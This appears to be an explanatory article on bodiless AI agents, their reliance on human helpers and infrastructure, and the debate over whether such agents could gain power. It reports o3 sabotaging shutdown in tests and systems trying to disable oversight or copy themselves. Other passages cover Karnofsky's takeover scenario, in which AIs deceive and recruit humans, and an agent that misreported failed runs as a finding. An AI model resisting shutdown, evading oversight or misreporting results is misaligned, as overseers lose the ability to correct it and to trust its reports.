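# Digital AI agents and their dependence on people, robots and infrastructure

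## What a body limits and what software escapes

An AI agent is an AI model placed in software that lets it use tools over many steps to pursue a goal. On its own, a model such as those behind ChatGPT takes in text or images and produces text. Tools such as a web browser, a program that edits files or a connection to a payment service turn that text into actions. A digital agent is an AI agent that has no body and acts only through computers and networks.

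Definitions of AI agents differ on borderline cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, describes agents as systems that pursue goals, often stated by users in ordinary language, with tools that include memory, a computer interface and web browsers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, counts a system as an agent if it can do most tasks independently while leaving critical decisions to its user. In practice, the system must be able to choose its tools and to change things on a computer as well as read them. A chatbot that only answers questions does not qualify.

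### How a digital agent acts

An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic describes in *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models. The software sends the model the user's request, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with text, a tool request, or both. The software runs any requested tool and sends back the result, which the model uses to produce its next response. The cycle repeats until a response contains no tool request.

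In an example from Anthropic, a programmer wants some failing tests fixed. In the first round, the model requests a test run, which shows three failures. In the second, it requests the two relevant files. In the third, it requests an edit to one of them and another test run. The tests pass, and the model reports the fix. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, stresses that the model never executes a command itself. The surrounding software, called the harness or scaffolding, does that.

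This division of work explains why two agents with the same model can have very different reach. One may only be able to draft a letter, while the other can also send it and pay the postage. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) analyse an agent as a combination of a model, a harness, the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. They point out that a capable model may have no authority to act, while a weak one may be given broad credentials.

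An instance is one running copy of a model, and many can run at once. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose agent starts seventeen copies of itself when told to speed up the internet connection. The paper adds that even a single conversation can move between chips in data centres on several continents. So an agent, unlike a person, has no fixed location, although every chip that runs it has one.

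### The limits of a body, one by one

A person can be in only one place at a time, but a digital agent can run as several instances, each working on a separate task. Computing cost limits it instead, because every instance occupies chips that someone pays for. Anthropic lets an operator set a dollar ceiling that covers an agent and all the subagents it starts, though there is no ceiling by default. Once spending reaches the ceiling, no further subagents can start and any still running in the background stop.

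A person must also travel to act elsewhere, which takes time. An agent escapes this limit only in part, since it can act almost at once on anything a network reaches but needs help to act on anything else. Even on the network, passwords, permissions and blocked connections restrict it. An operator can approve some tools in advance, forbid others, or require a person's consent each time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a product from the chip maker Nvidia that isolates each agent and can quarantine, from separate hardware, any agent that tries to leave its environment. When Anthropic's software refuses to let a model use a tool, the model receives the refusal as a message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

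Fatigue is harder to classify, because software doesn't tire but its mistakes still limit how long anyone can leave it alone. If an agent succeeds on each run with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p* to the power *k*. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will complete ten runs without a failure only about 35 per cent of the time. This calculation comes from Zhu and Cai's discussion of τ-bench, a test of agents on retail and airline customer service, where consistency over repeated attempts fell well below success on a single one. They also discuss "time horizons", which give the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. They caution that a long horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the number of hours an agent can safely run unattended.

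An AI agent has no legal identity and can't easily get one, while a person can't shed theirs. This may help somebody who wants to hide behind an agent, but in ordinary commerce it is mostly an obstacle. An agent has no passport or social security number, and according to *The Agent Economy* (2026) it cannot use conventional financial services or enter a binding agreement without a legal entity to sponsor it. Even a shell company leaves human directors or beneficiaries in the chain. The paper argues for blockchain payments as the remedy, so it may overstate the gap, and cryptocurrency does let agents partly bypass the banks. Most agents use someone else's identity, usually through their user's card and accounts.

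Several legal scholars and engineers want to make that borrowing explicit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "identity binding", in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to a particular instance of an agent or to its actions. The name need not be public. For example, an agent's internet phone call could carry a tag that lets only the authorities trace a scam to whoever controls the agent. Arbel and colleagues call this kind of link "thin" identity and compare it with banks' know-your-customer rules.

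The last limit is exposure to arrest and injury. An adult who breaks the law can lose liberty, money and standing, and remembering that loss shapes their later behavior. Blycha and colleagues argue that this deterrent fails for an agent, which has no body to confine and no assets of its own. Liability falls on a responsible person after the event. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misstatements and rejected the argument that the chatbot answered for itself. Blycha and colleagues promote their own registry of agents as the remedy, but the ruling suggests that existing law works reasonably well when everyone knows whose agent it was, though problems arise when nobody knows.

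Researchers disagree about whether a penalty could work on the agent itself. Blycha and colleagues find no demonstrated effect of a sanction on what an agent does next. Arbel and colleagues think that a system which pursues goals will adjust when an action loses it money or computing power. They propose companies that AI systems would run and humans would own, so that courts would have something to seize. The disagreement is over how coherently agents pursue goals and whether a court could tell which of many copies to penalise.

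Shutdown is the closest thing software has to injury. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt stated that no other copy existed. The tests were contrived and don't establish that any model fears anything, but they suggest that threatening to stop one instance may have little effect on a system with others still running. Control of the chips or accounts is the real substitute for arrest, because whoever has it can still stop the system.

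### One errand, step by step

Suppose a registered parcel is waiting at a post office across town, and in the morning a resident tells a digital agent to have it delivered by evening. The Decoder's news report *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists a similar job, collecting a registered package from a US post office, among those offered on RentAHuman, a website where software can hire people. Postal rules vary, so assume this office requires identification and a signature, and lets the addressee authorise someone else in writing.

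| Step | Kind |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the notice for the tracking number, office and closing time | Digital |
| 2. Check the route and work out the latest possible collection time | Digital |
| 3. Compare couriers and request quotes | Digital |
| 4. Book one through an account and a bank card | Digital, but tied to a human identity |
| 5. Prepare a letter that authorises the courier to collect, with the resident's signature and a copy of the resident's ID | Digital, but tied to a human identity |
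| 6. Travel to the post office | Physical |
| 7. Show ID, sign, and take the parcel from the clerk | Physical, and tied to the courier's own identity |
| 8. Carry the parcel across town | Physical |
| 9. Follow the courier's messages and rebook if something goes wrong | Digital |
| 10. Hand the parcel over at the door | Physical |
| 11. Check the proof of delivery and release payment | Digital, but tied to a human identity |

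A physical step is a part of a task that needs someone or something present at a particular place. Four of the eleven steps here are physical, and they determine how long the task takes. The agent may finish the first three steps in minutes, but a thousand extra instances would not shorten the drive, because there is one parcel and one counter. The agent can write the whole letter in step 5, but the letter's force comes from the resident's consent, and pasting in a signature without that consent would be forgery.

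In step 11, the agent cannot see the doorstep, so it depends on a photograph, a scan or a message from the resident. Zhu and Cai count success as verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it, and in this errand a person at the door supplies that evidence.

The errand shows three kinds of dependence. One is on people. The courier and the clerk provide labour by driving and releasing the parcel, and the resident provides the name on the account and the letter. The central point of *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on agents that recruit human workers, is that by hiring a person, an agent gains that person's physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and meeting others. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the term "disembodied" for agents of this kind, which affect the physical world only through intermediaries.

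Agents also depend on machines. The courier needs a van, and a delivery robot might one day replace both. An agent can already send commands to some programmable devices, such as microscopes or robot arms that accept instructions from software. But in early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed household work among the tasks that AI systems could not usefully do through robots. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a robotic body as one channel of influence alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. On that view, what an agent can bring about depends on the actions its connections permit.

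A software agent also depends on the infrastructure that runs it: chips, electricity, networks and the company that operates them. Arbel and colleagues write that an AI without computing power cannot even run. If the service fails, a courier the agent has booked may still arrive, but the agent cannot find another if the van breaks down.

A chokepoint is a step that an agent cannot avoid and where somebody can notice what is happening and refuse. The postal clerk is one, because only that office holds the parcel and the clerk inspects the papers before handing it over. A single courier is not a chokepoint, because the agent can book another. The electricity company meets only the first condition, because the agent needs power but the supplier sees nothing of the errand and so has no grounds to object.

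### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence about these dependencies ranges from philosophical argument to engineering calculation, and the claims it can support vary accordingly.

- Arguments about the power of a bodiless agent can expose the assumption on which a conclusion rests. They can't settle how likely the assumption is to hold.
- Labour statistics count work that people now do in person. They are weaker on how much of it employers could reorganise so that one visit does the work of five.
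- Experiments measure performance with a stated model, set of tools and budget. Zhu and Cai warn that benchmarks tend to miss live permissions and changing interfaces, and that a controlled physical experiment shows feasibility without showing that a machine can work repeatedly and unattended.
- Marketplace data record what someone offered to pay for. A posted job is not a finished one, and a single website is a poor sample of an economy.
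- Incident reports establish that something happened outside a planned test. They give no rate, because nobody has counted the occasions on which nothing went wrong, and often the company that built the agent wrote the report.
- Engineering estimates of how long chips or power supplies would last without human upkeep are only as good as their assumptions about repairs and spare parts.

The age of a test result matters as well. In the original study of WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, the best agent completed 14.41 per cent of the tasks and humans completed 78.24 per cent. OpenAI later reported 58.1 per cent for its own computer-using agent. Zhu and Cai note that this figure came from the company itself, and they treat the early scores as historical baselines. Any failure rate for an agent needs to be reported with its date and test set-up.

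## Arguments about whether an agent without a body can be powerful

The parcel errand went smoothly because nobody objected to it. Writers on AI risk argue about a harder case, in which an agent pursues something that people would stop if they understood it. Power here means the ability to bring about large physical changes despite such opposition. Some writers think lacking a body makes little difference to an agent's power, since people and machines can do the physical work for it. Others think depending on them is a serious weakness. A separate question is why society should fear an agent that is no more capable than the ordinary people it already leaves free to act.

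### The arms-and-legs argument

The case that a body is no great obstacle has this form:

1. An agent with an internet connection can obtain money, and can persuade or deceive people, without being present anywhere.
2. Money, persuasion and deception will get people to carry out physical steps.
3. The steps that people will carry out on those terms add up to everything a powerful actor needs, and they finish before anyone intervenes.
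4. Therefore an agent can be powerful without a body.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea that an AI without a body can be powerful by using people as its arms and legs in *Superintelligence* (2014). His AI is far more intelligent than any person. It can break into software across the world, manipulate human psychology, make money quickly, and plan well enough to avoid any attempt that humans might detect. The conclusion follows almost trivially from these assumptions, so the argument is weak evidence about agents with more ordinary abilities.

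Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, tries to show that AIs could defeat humanity without superhuman abilities. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines AIs that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity and leaves aside why they would want to. Their advantage is that there could be so many of them. He assumes that training such a system takes about 10³⁰ calculations (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for one year. He compares this with 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

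That figure depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he roughly estimates that matching the speed of human text processing takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His estimate for OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles is about 10²⁰. Karnofsky's budget would run about 30 million copies for a year at 10¹⁵, but only about 300 at 10²⁰. Running costs have dropped a great deal since o3, so 300 is not a forecast, but anyone who argues from numbers has to state how much computation they assume each copy needs.

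In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs need people most at the start. They could win human allies through deception, threats or honest offers of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers, which he points out generally doesn't require anyone to turn up in person, and buy property. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities would struggle to notice anything wrong while the AIs earned money, ran more copies and eventually directed factories and military equipment.

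The claim about money is easy to accept for small sums. For large sums, an agent would have trouble with the identity rules that banks and contracts impose, and Karnofsky's answer is mostly that a human ally could hold the accounts. So the claim about money depends partly on the claim about recruiting people.

An agent could plausibly recruit people for ordinary jobs, since couriers and cleaners already work for customers they never meet. But a courier accepts a job because it looks like other jobs. An agent that needs something odd or dangerous done has to pay more, lie more convincingly, or split the work into pieces that each look harmless. Splitting the work requires more helpers, and the pieces have to fit together even though none of the helpers knows what they are for.

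The weakest part of the argument is the step from many small jobs to power over people who resist. Karnofsky supports it with an analogy. He thinks we should worry if a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. That seems right, but most of the worry comes from the size of the population, so the analogy doesn't carry over to a single agent or a few hundred. It also leaves out that people can switch off the servers AIs run on, which they couldn't do to humans on another planet. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but doubts it would stop a large population that had secured even a modest amount of safe property. He describes his list of ways to secure such property as speculative.

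Aguirre describes how an agent could gain power without recruiting anyone. A chief executive whose rivals use faster AI advisers can't ignore such advice without falling behind, and neither can a military commander whose enemy relies on it. The advice keeps proving good, until the human only approves whatever the system proposes. The agent then directs staff, vehicles and factories through the human's position. This requires less of the agent than Karnofsky's version does, since it doesn't need allies or secrecy, but the people in charge would have to keep extending its authority while they still had the formal right to withdraw it. Aguirre expects them to lose the practical ability to do so, and he compares switching off such systems with switching off the oil companies or the internet.

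In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a fast AI would depend on human hands only temporarily. He considers a mind that thinks like a human but a million times faster, so that a subjective year passes every 31 seconds. Many people take comfort in the idea that such a mind could act only as fast as it could order human hands to work, which Yudkowsky calls a failure of imagination. He compares the AI to a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. People in the box would put all their creativity into finding the shortest path to faster arms. The AI would likewise use slow human services only until it had "rapid infrastructure", meaning equipment that works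 at closer to its own speed. He imagines that this might take about a week, which would give the AI around 19,500 subjective years to think.

### Slow matter and unwilling helpers

The opposing argument is that physical processes take time, whoever gives the orders. Concrete takes days to harden, and ships take weeks to cross an ocean. Yudkowsky answers that no law of nature forces physical operations to take seconds, since molecules interact in a tiny fraction of a billionth of a second. This is true, but it concerns how fast a machine could work once it existed. Somebody has to build the first one with slow tools, and an untested design usually contains mistakes that only building it will reveal. A modern engineer stranded in ancient Rome might understand the steam turbine but would have no steel strong enough to make one. Years of extra thought would help the engineer choose a better sequence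 of steps, but would not make any step finish sooner.

Yudkowsky presents the one-week path only as something he is thinking of, warns that every added detail makes a story less probable, and admits that he doesn't know the shortest route. He advises engineers to assume that an AI could do anything at all, because a design that would hurt people if it had unlimited power is a bad design, however much power it turns out to have. This is a sensible rule for someone designing a system, but it is not an estimate of how powerful a given agent would be.

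Slow physical processes also hold back the agent's opponents. If an agent and a government both depend on lorries and factories, the agent loses its advantage in speed but doesn't fall behind. The delay gives people time to notice what the agent is doing, though this helps only if somebody is watching. How much a few physical steps slow a whole project depends on their share of the work.

Helpers can also refuse. Refusal is a serious obstacle at a chokepoint such as the postal clerk, but much less of one when the agent can ask someone else. Even at a chokepoint, helpers may comply because they have been deceived about the purpose of the step, or because they have been threatened.

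Karnofsky expects some warning signs of an AI takeover but doubts that people would act on them in time. He argues that civil wars and revolutions also give some warning, then break out quickly once the participants see a chance to win together. The comparison depends on his assumption that AIs across the world side with one another, including those that people use for help. If most AIs stayed loyal to their users, people would have a large, fast workforce for catching the others. Karnofsky also dismisses a balance of power between rival AIs because he thinks the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans would decide the matter, but this too is persuasive only if the AIs take the same side.

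### The upkeep argument

An agent that turned against people might also lose the people who keep it running. *Memetic Judo #2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a typical version in order to rebut it. The imagined sceptic says that an AI would probably not turn against people while it depended on them to maintain its servers and power supply. In full, the argument needs these steps:

1. Chips, cooling systems and power stations need human labour.
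2. A system that killed or drove away its human workforce would lose that labour before it could replace it.
3. A system that pursues goals avoids actions that would end its own operation.
4. Therefore such a system will not turn against people while the dependence lasts.

According to the post, people who say an agent without a body can't be powerful usually haven't thought enough about it. That is a little unfair, since their argument gives a good reason to doubt that a competent system with long-term plans would attack suddenly, though it proves less than they tend to want.

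The argument that dependence on people limits an AI system's power has a gap, because a system can need people's labour without needing their goodwill. Employers, armies and slave states have all relied on workers who wished them ill. A system could pay, deceive or threaten its technicians, or keep a small group of caretakers comfortable, while it acted against everyone else. Running a data centre takes few people, though the industries that supply its spare parts employ a great many. The argument is therefore much stronger if the necessary workforce is most of an industrial economy than if it is a few thousand specialists.

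The upkeep argument also makes a doubtful assumption about motives. A system whose goal will be complete by Friday has no reason to protect next year's supply of spare parts, and a system that reasons badly may overlook its dependence on upkeep. The argument is therefore awkward for sceptics who also think that AI agents are not very capable, because it assumes that the agent is clever enough to see that it needs people.

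Digital agents' dependence on people may not last. Aguirre expects robots to take over much physical labour not long after highly capable AI starts designing them. He gives an 85 per cent chance that AI will reach human-level skill in acting in the physical world by combining current methods with other known techniques, 5 per cent that scaling up current methods will be enough, and 10 per cent that it will take new ones. These are one physicist's guesses about how it will happen, not when. Until then, an agent that understood its need for human upkeep would have a reason to behave well and to help develop the robots. Karnofsky describes AIs that mostly behave themselves while their numbers and power grow, then act when they see an opportunity to win. If he is right, good behaviour while AIs depend on people would reveal little about how they would behave afterwards. Engineering estimates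 of how long hardware could run without people would show how much protection the dependence gives.

### The argument from ordinary people

Society lets adults with no special expertise act on their own initiative in most areas of life. They may start businesses, write to strangers, hire help and change their plans, and nobody demands proof of good character first. So it is natural to ask why an agent with the same abilities shouldn't have the same freedom:

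1. Society lets ordinary people act autonomously and generally, and the results are safe enough.
2. An AI agent could have about the same ability as an ordinary person.
3. An actor's ability determines how dangerous its freedom is.
4. Therefore society can safely let such an agent act autonomously and generally.

The precedent is narrower than it sounds, because people need a licence to drive or practise medicine, and a sensible employer doesn't give a new recruit the keys to the safe. A defender of the argument can accept this and ask only that agents face similar rules.

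Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, an account of an interview with him, reports his view that only humans currently have all three. That observation alone could be used for or against his proposal. For example, if humans are tolerable, then the combination cannot be intolerable in itself.

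Aguirre comes close to accepting the argument from ordinary people. He grants that there is a case that autonomous AI at the level of a human expert could be manageable, because the world already contains many clever, independent people who are "more-or-less manageable". But he objects that AI would not stay at that level, because developers compete for profit and power, users can't risk falling behind, and capable systems would help to design better ones. Yudkowsky argues similarly. He says that a single hostile AI with the talents of a human genius would not be much more of a threat than a hostile human genius, then asks why progress would stop there.

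This objection is a forecast, so it doesn't show that an agent kept at an ordinary level of ability would be unsafe. Someone who found it convincing could respond by capping ability, but a cap would be hard to define. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. Aguirre doubts that there is a single human level, because people differ so much and have so many kinds of ability. He adds that people are more reliable than they look. Someone who completes a twenty-step task correctly half the time must be getting each step right about 97 per cent of the time, and people do such tasks constantly. An agent could match an ordinary person on an exam and still be much less reliable on long tasks.

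### What a body contributes to the precedent

A more direct reply is that limited ability is not the only thing that keeps ordinary people from doing great harm. They also get tired, can be in only one place at a time and risk arrest, and many institutions rely on the effort it takes a person to do things. Aguirre asks what would happen to the courts if filing a lawsuit were almost free, and to security systems if tricking people into granting access became cheap, easy and risk-free. He imagines a crime syndicate whose AI could impersonate, spy on and blackmail thousands of victims at once. His example assumes an AI at the level of top experts, but blackmail doesn't require that much skill. An AI with the skill of a mediocre con artist would already be a new kind of problem if it could do the work of a thousand con artists at once.

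Aguirre lists other advantages of software: it runs faster with more computing power, communicates at machine speed, and passes any expertise it acquires on to its copies. None of these makes a single instance better at any one task, so a test that compares an agent with a person task by task would miss them.

Copying also makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of being seriously dishonest, independently of the others. About ten will be, and the remaining 990 will include employers, neighbours and police officers who get in their way. Now suppose 1,000 instances run on one model, which has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden dishonest tendency that every copy shares. The expected number of dishonest actors is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of all 1,000. Experience with ordinary people is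 of little help in predicting this kind of shared failure. Real agents probably fall somewhere between the two cases, because different instructions and circumstances make copies of the same model behave differently.

Defenders of the argument can point out that a digital agent has fewer options than a person of equal ability, who could do the same things online with a laptop and could also leave the house, drive a car or hit somebody. The agent needs a helper for each physical act, and the helper may refuse. Its operator can also record what it does and stop it. Aguirre concedes that a rogue AI could in principle pose a relatively minor risk if people could still shut it down. But he also reports that in some tests present-day systems have tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere, so shutdown is not guaranteed to work.

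The counter-reply seems right for one instance that runs at human speed for an identifiable owner. It fails once the agent does something that no person with a laptop can do, such as running ten thousand instances. Suppose one person can do at most *h* harm, one instance can do at most *a*, and there are *n* instances. If harms simply add up, the agent is safer than the person only while *n* × *a* is less than *h*. An agent whose instances could each do a hundredth of a person's harm would stop being safer at a hundred copies. But many harms don't add up this way. Extra instances gained nothing at the post-office counter, whereas a thousand instances that send fraudulent messages can reach about a thousand times as many victims as one. An agent's lack of a body therefore protects people best against violence and the theft of objects, and least against fraud, harassment and hacking.

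Part of the disagreement is about human nature. In a 2016 post on Econlib, an economics website, a writer replied to Yudkowsky that no creature is "automatically nice", humanity included, so the lack of guaranteed niceness is a flimsy reason to fear AI. The writer accepted that AIs might well be dangerous, but only because many governments would deliberately make them so, and found this no scarier than the hostile governments that already exist. The point about motives is fair, but it compares AIs with governments, in which a great many people act under one direction, rather than with ordinary individuals. Nobody gives a government the freedom of a private citizen just because its officials are ordinary people. If thousands of AI instances, each about as capable as an ordinary person, work towards one goal, the rules that society applies to organisations, such as audits and limits on their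 powers, are a better precedent than the freedom of a private person.

Anyone who relies on the argument from ordinary people therefore has to show that agents can keep the features that make such people tolerable: a limited number of instances, an owner who answers for them, a working off switch, and abilities that do not grow unnoticed. Opponents have to do more than point out that software can copy itself. They have to identify harms that many mediocre instances could do but one person with a laptop could not, and show that existing defences would fail to contain those harms even though the defences can run as many copies.

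### The questions of fact

Some of the dispute concerns motives that no present-day evidence can settle. The rest turns on questions that people could investigate:

- How much of what a powerful actor needs done requires somebody on the spot, and how far can better planning reduce it? Yudkowsky's rapid route needs the answer to be "very little, and only at the start".
- How often do people carry out an agent's instructions when the job is unusual, and how often do they refuse or report it? The arms-and-legs argument needs enough willing or deceived helpers at every step, including the steps that look suspicious.
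- When will robots and programmable devices be able to do the work that helpers do now? This decides when the upkeep argument expires.
- How many workers keep chips, cooling and power going, and how long would the equipment last without them?
- How many instances could an agent run without its operator or a cloud provider noticing, and at what cost? Three hundred copies and 300 million copies are different problems.
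- Do instances of one model, or of rival models, actually act together when their instructions don't tell them to? Karnofsky's scenario requires it, and so does the worst case for a crowd of ordinary-level agents.

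## How much work needs someone on the spot

The best-known count of work that needs a person on site comes from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when economists wanted to know who could keep working through a lockdown. They weren't studying AI, so their figures need some adjusting before they apply to digital agents.

### Jobs a person can do from home

In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman classified US occupations by whether people could do them entirely from home. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that includes surveys of workers about what their occupations involve. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, the answers showed that people in it work outdoors every day or that operating vehicles or equipment is very important to it. After weighting each occupation by the number of people in it, they found that people could do about 37 per cent of US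 jobs from home. Those jobs accounted for about 46 per cent of all wages, so on average they paid roughly 45 per cent more than the other jobs.

The 37 per cent figure is based on classifying whole jobs rather than individual tasks. A laboratory manager who spends one hour a day at the bench and seven at a desk counts as wholly on site, so the figure leaves out a great deal of desk work. It therefore understates how much work is open to an agent that can take over part of a job.

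It is too high in another way, because "from home" refers to a person working at home. A remote accountant has a legal identity, and hands that can plug in a new laptop when the old one fails. A digital agent would have to rely on a person for both, as the agent in the parcel errand did.

Jobs that can be done at home account for 46 per cent of wages, but that does not mean they would produce 46 per cent of output on their own. Dingel and Neiman warn in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?* that these jobs and on-site jobs probably complement each other. For example, an architect's drawings are worth little if nobody builds the house.

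### Tasks, and who uses AI for them

Newer studies look at tasks. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* compares the share of tasks in each group of occupations that language models could theoretically help with and the share for which people already use Claude at work. In computer and mathematical occupations the theoretical share is 94 per cent and the observed share is 33 per cent. In office and administrative work the theoretical share is 90 per cent. The company counts physical farm work among the tasks that AI cannot do. The theoretical figures rest on ratings of whether a model, with suitable software around it, could at least halve the time a task takes. Halving the time is a much weaker condition than doing the task alone, so 94 per cent is not an estimate of what an agent could take over. The observed figures leave out work that people do with other companies' models.

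Anthropic made a stricter estimate in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude. It weighted each task by how often Claude succeeds at it and how much it matters to the job. By this measure, Claude covered large parts of some occupations, such as data entry and database design, which consist almost entirely of computer work.

Respondents to a survey in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) said AI could do a larger share of their work than observed use in their occupations would imply. Over 35 per cent expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year. People who answer an AI company's survey probably use AI more than most, so the survey is weak evidence about cooks or electricians.

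In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) collected the largest set of task ratings, with more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI handled over 6,000 tasks drawn from O*NET. They found that AI has improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. They included only text-based tasks, so their results don't measure how much work must be done on site.

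The economists' headline number is about people and the task ratings are about assistance, so neither measures whether an agent can finish a piece of remote work and hand it over.

### What agents finish now

The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, released in October 2025 by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how much remote freelance work AI agents can do. It consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on the job site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

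At launch the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent, or six projects out of 240. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the highest score so far, 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1 per cent.) The increase took less than a year. Some of it probably came from a better set-up, because the testers raised the budget per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. The leaderboard has no scores for models Anthropic and OpenAI have released since.

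Multiplying 15.8 per cent by the 37 per cent of jobs that people can do from home would give a meaningless figure, because the index samples freelance projects and excludes anything that involves physical labour, direct contact with a client or results that take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that agents could do a whole digital job. Their employer, the research institute Epoch AI, marks the benchmark "Not enough info" in its catalogue entry, *Remote Labor Index*.

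A body would have prevented none of the failures. In Scale AI's analysis of the early agents, 45.6 per cent of failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7 per cent were incomplete, with some projects failing in several ways. When a newer model, GPT-5.5, was asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it, it built a crude model and made the picture with an image generator. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to catch this, and an automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety was bad at such checks. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. So for now a person has to inspect the work as well.

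Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. This is surprising, since Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. The mix of work may explain the difference. Agents finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly.

Epoch AI also tried agents on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) marked the results against the standards the institute applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and a human who submitted the same work would have had to revise or redo it. In one experiment Astra set a limit too low, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, and it then reported the failures as a discovery about the models it was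 testing. But the institute dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six it tested met the employee standard.

Clients are still hiring people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, reports that AI-related projects on the site have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies have an interest in that result, and it doesn't show what happened to the projects that clients stopped posting.

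### The speed limit

Even if agents overcome these failures and can do all the digital work in a job, the steps that need someone present still limit how fast the job can go.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 10 of them physical work. If an agent does the other 90 hours of work 50 times faster, that part takes 1.8 hours. The physical part still takes 10, so the whole job takes 11.8 hours, about 8.5 times faster than before. An infinitely fast agent would cut the total to 10 hours, a tenfold speedup. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning about programs that can run only partly in parallel.

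In general, if a fraction *p* of the work is physical, the digital part runs *s* times faster and *m* people share the physical part equally, then

gain = 1 / (*p*/*m* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

Five people could do the 10 hours of physical work in 2, which would cut the whole job to 3.8 hours, a speedup of about 26 times. With one person on site, adding a second would save five hours, while making the agent ten times faster again would save about an hour and a half.

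| Physical hours in a 100-hour job | Gain, digital part 50 times faster | Gain, digital part infinitely fast | Gain, 50 times faster and five people on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 100 | 46 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9 |

The last column is optimistic, since it assumes that the physical hours divide neatly. Often they don't:

- There may be one object or one place. Five couriers can't collect one parcel any faster than one can.
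- Each step may need the previous one to finish. Nobody can put up walls on a foundation that hasn't set.
- Some of the hours may be waiting. A cell culture grows at its own pace however many technicians watch it.
- One particular person may have to be there, such as a patient or the only engineer with a licence to sign off the work.
- The physical and digital steps may alternate. A mechanic who opens up a machine, reports what is inside and waits for instructions can't hand half of that to a colleague across town.

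Even when the work can be divided, each extra person has to travel to the site. If each of the five needs an hour to get there, the job takes 4.8 hours and the gain drops to about 21 times. The employer also pays for five journeys.

The speed limit applies to each job separately. An agent could run a thousand of these jobs at once and finish them all in 11.8 hours if it could find a thousand people to do the physical parts. The supply of people then becomes the constraint, but each person completes ten times as many jobs per hour as before. Total output can therefore grow rapidly despite the limit on each job, at least until there are no more people to hire.

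### Weak links across an economy

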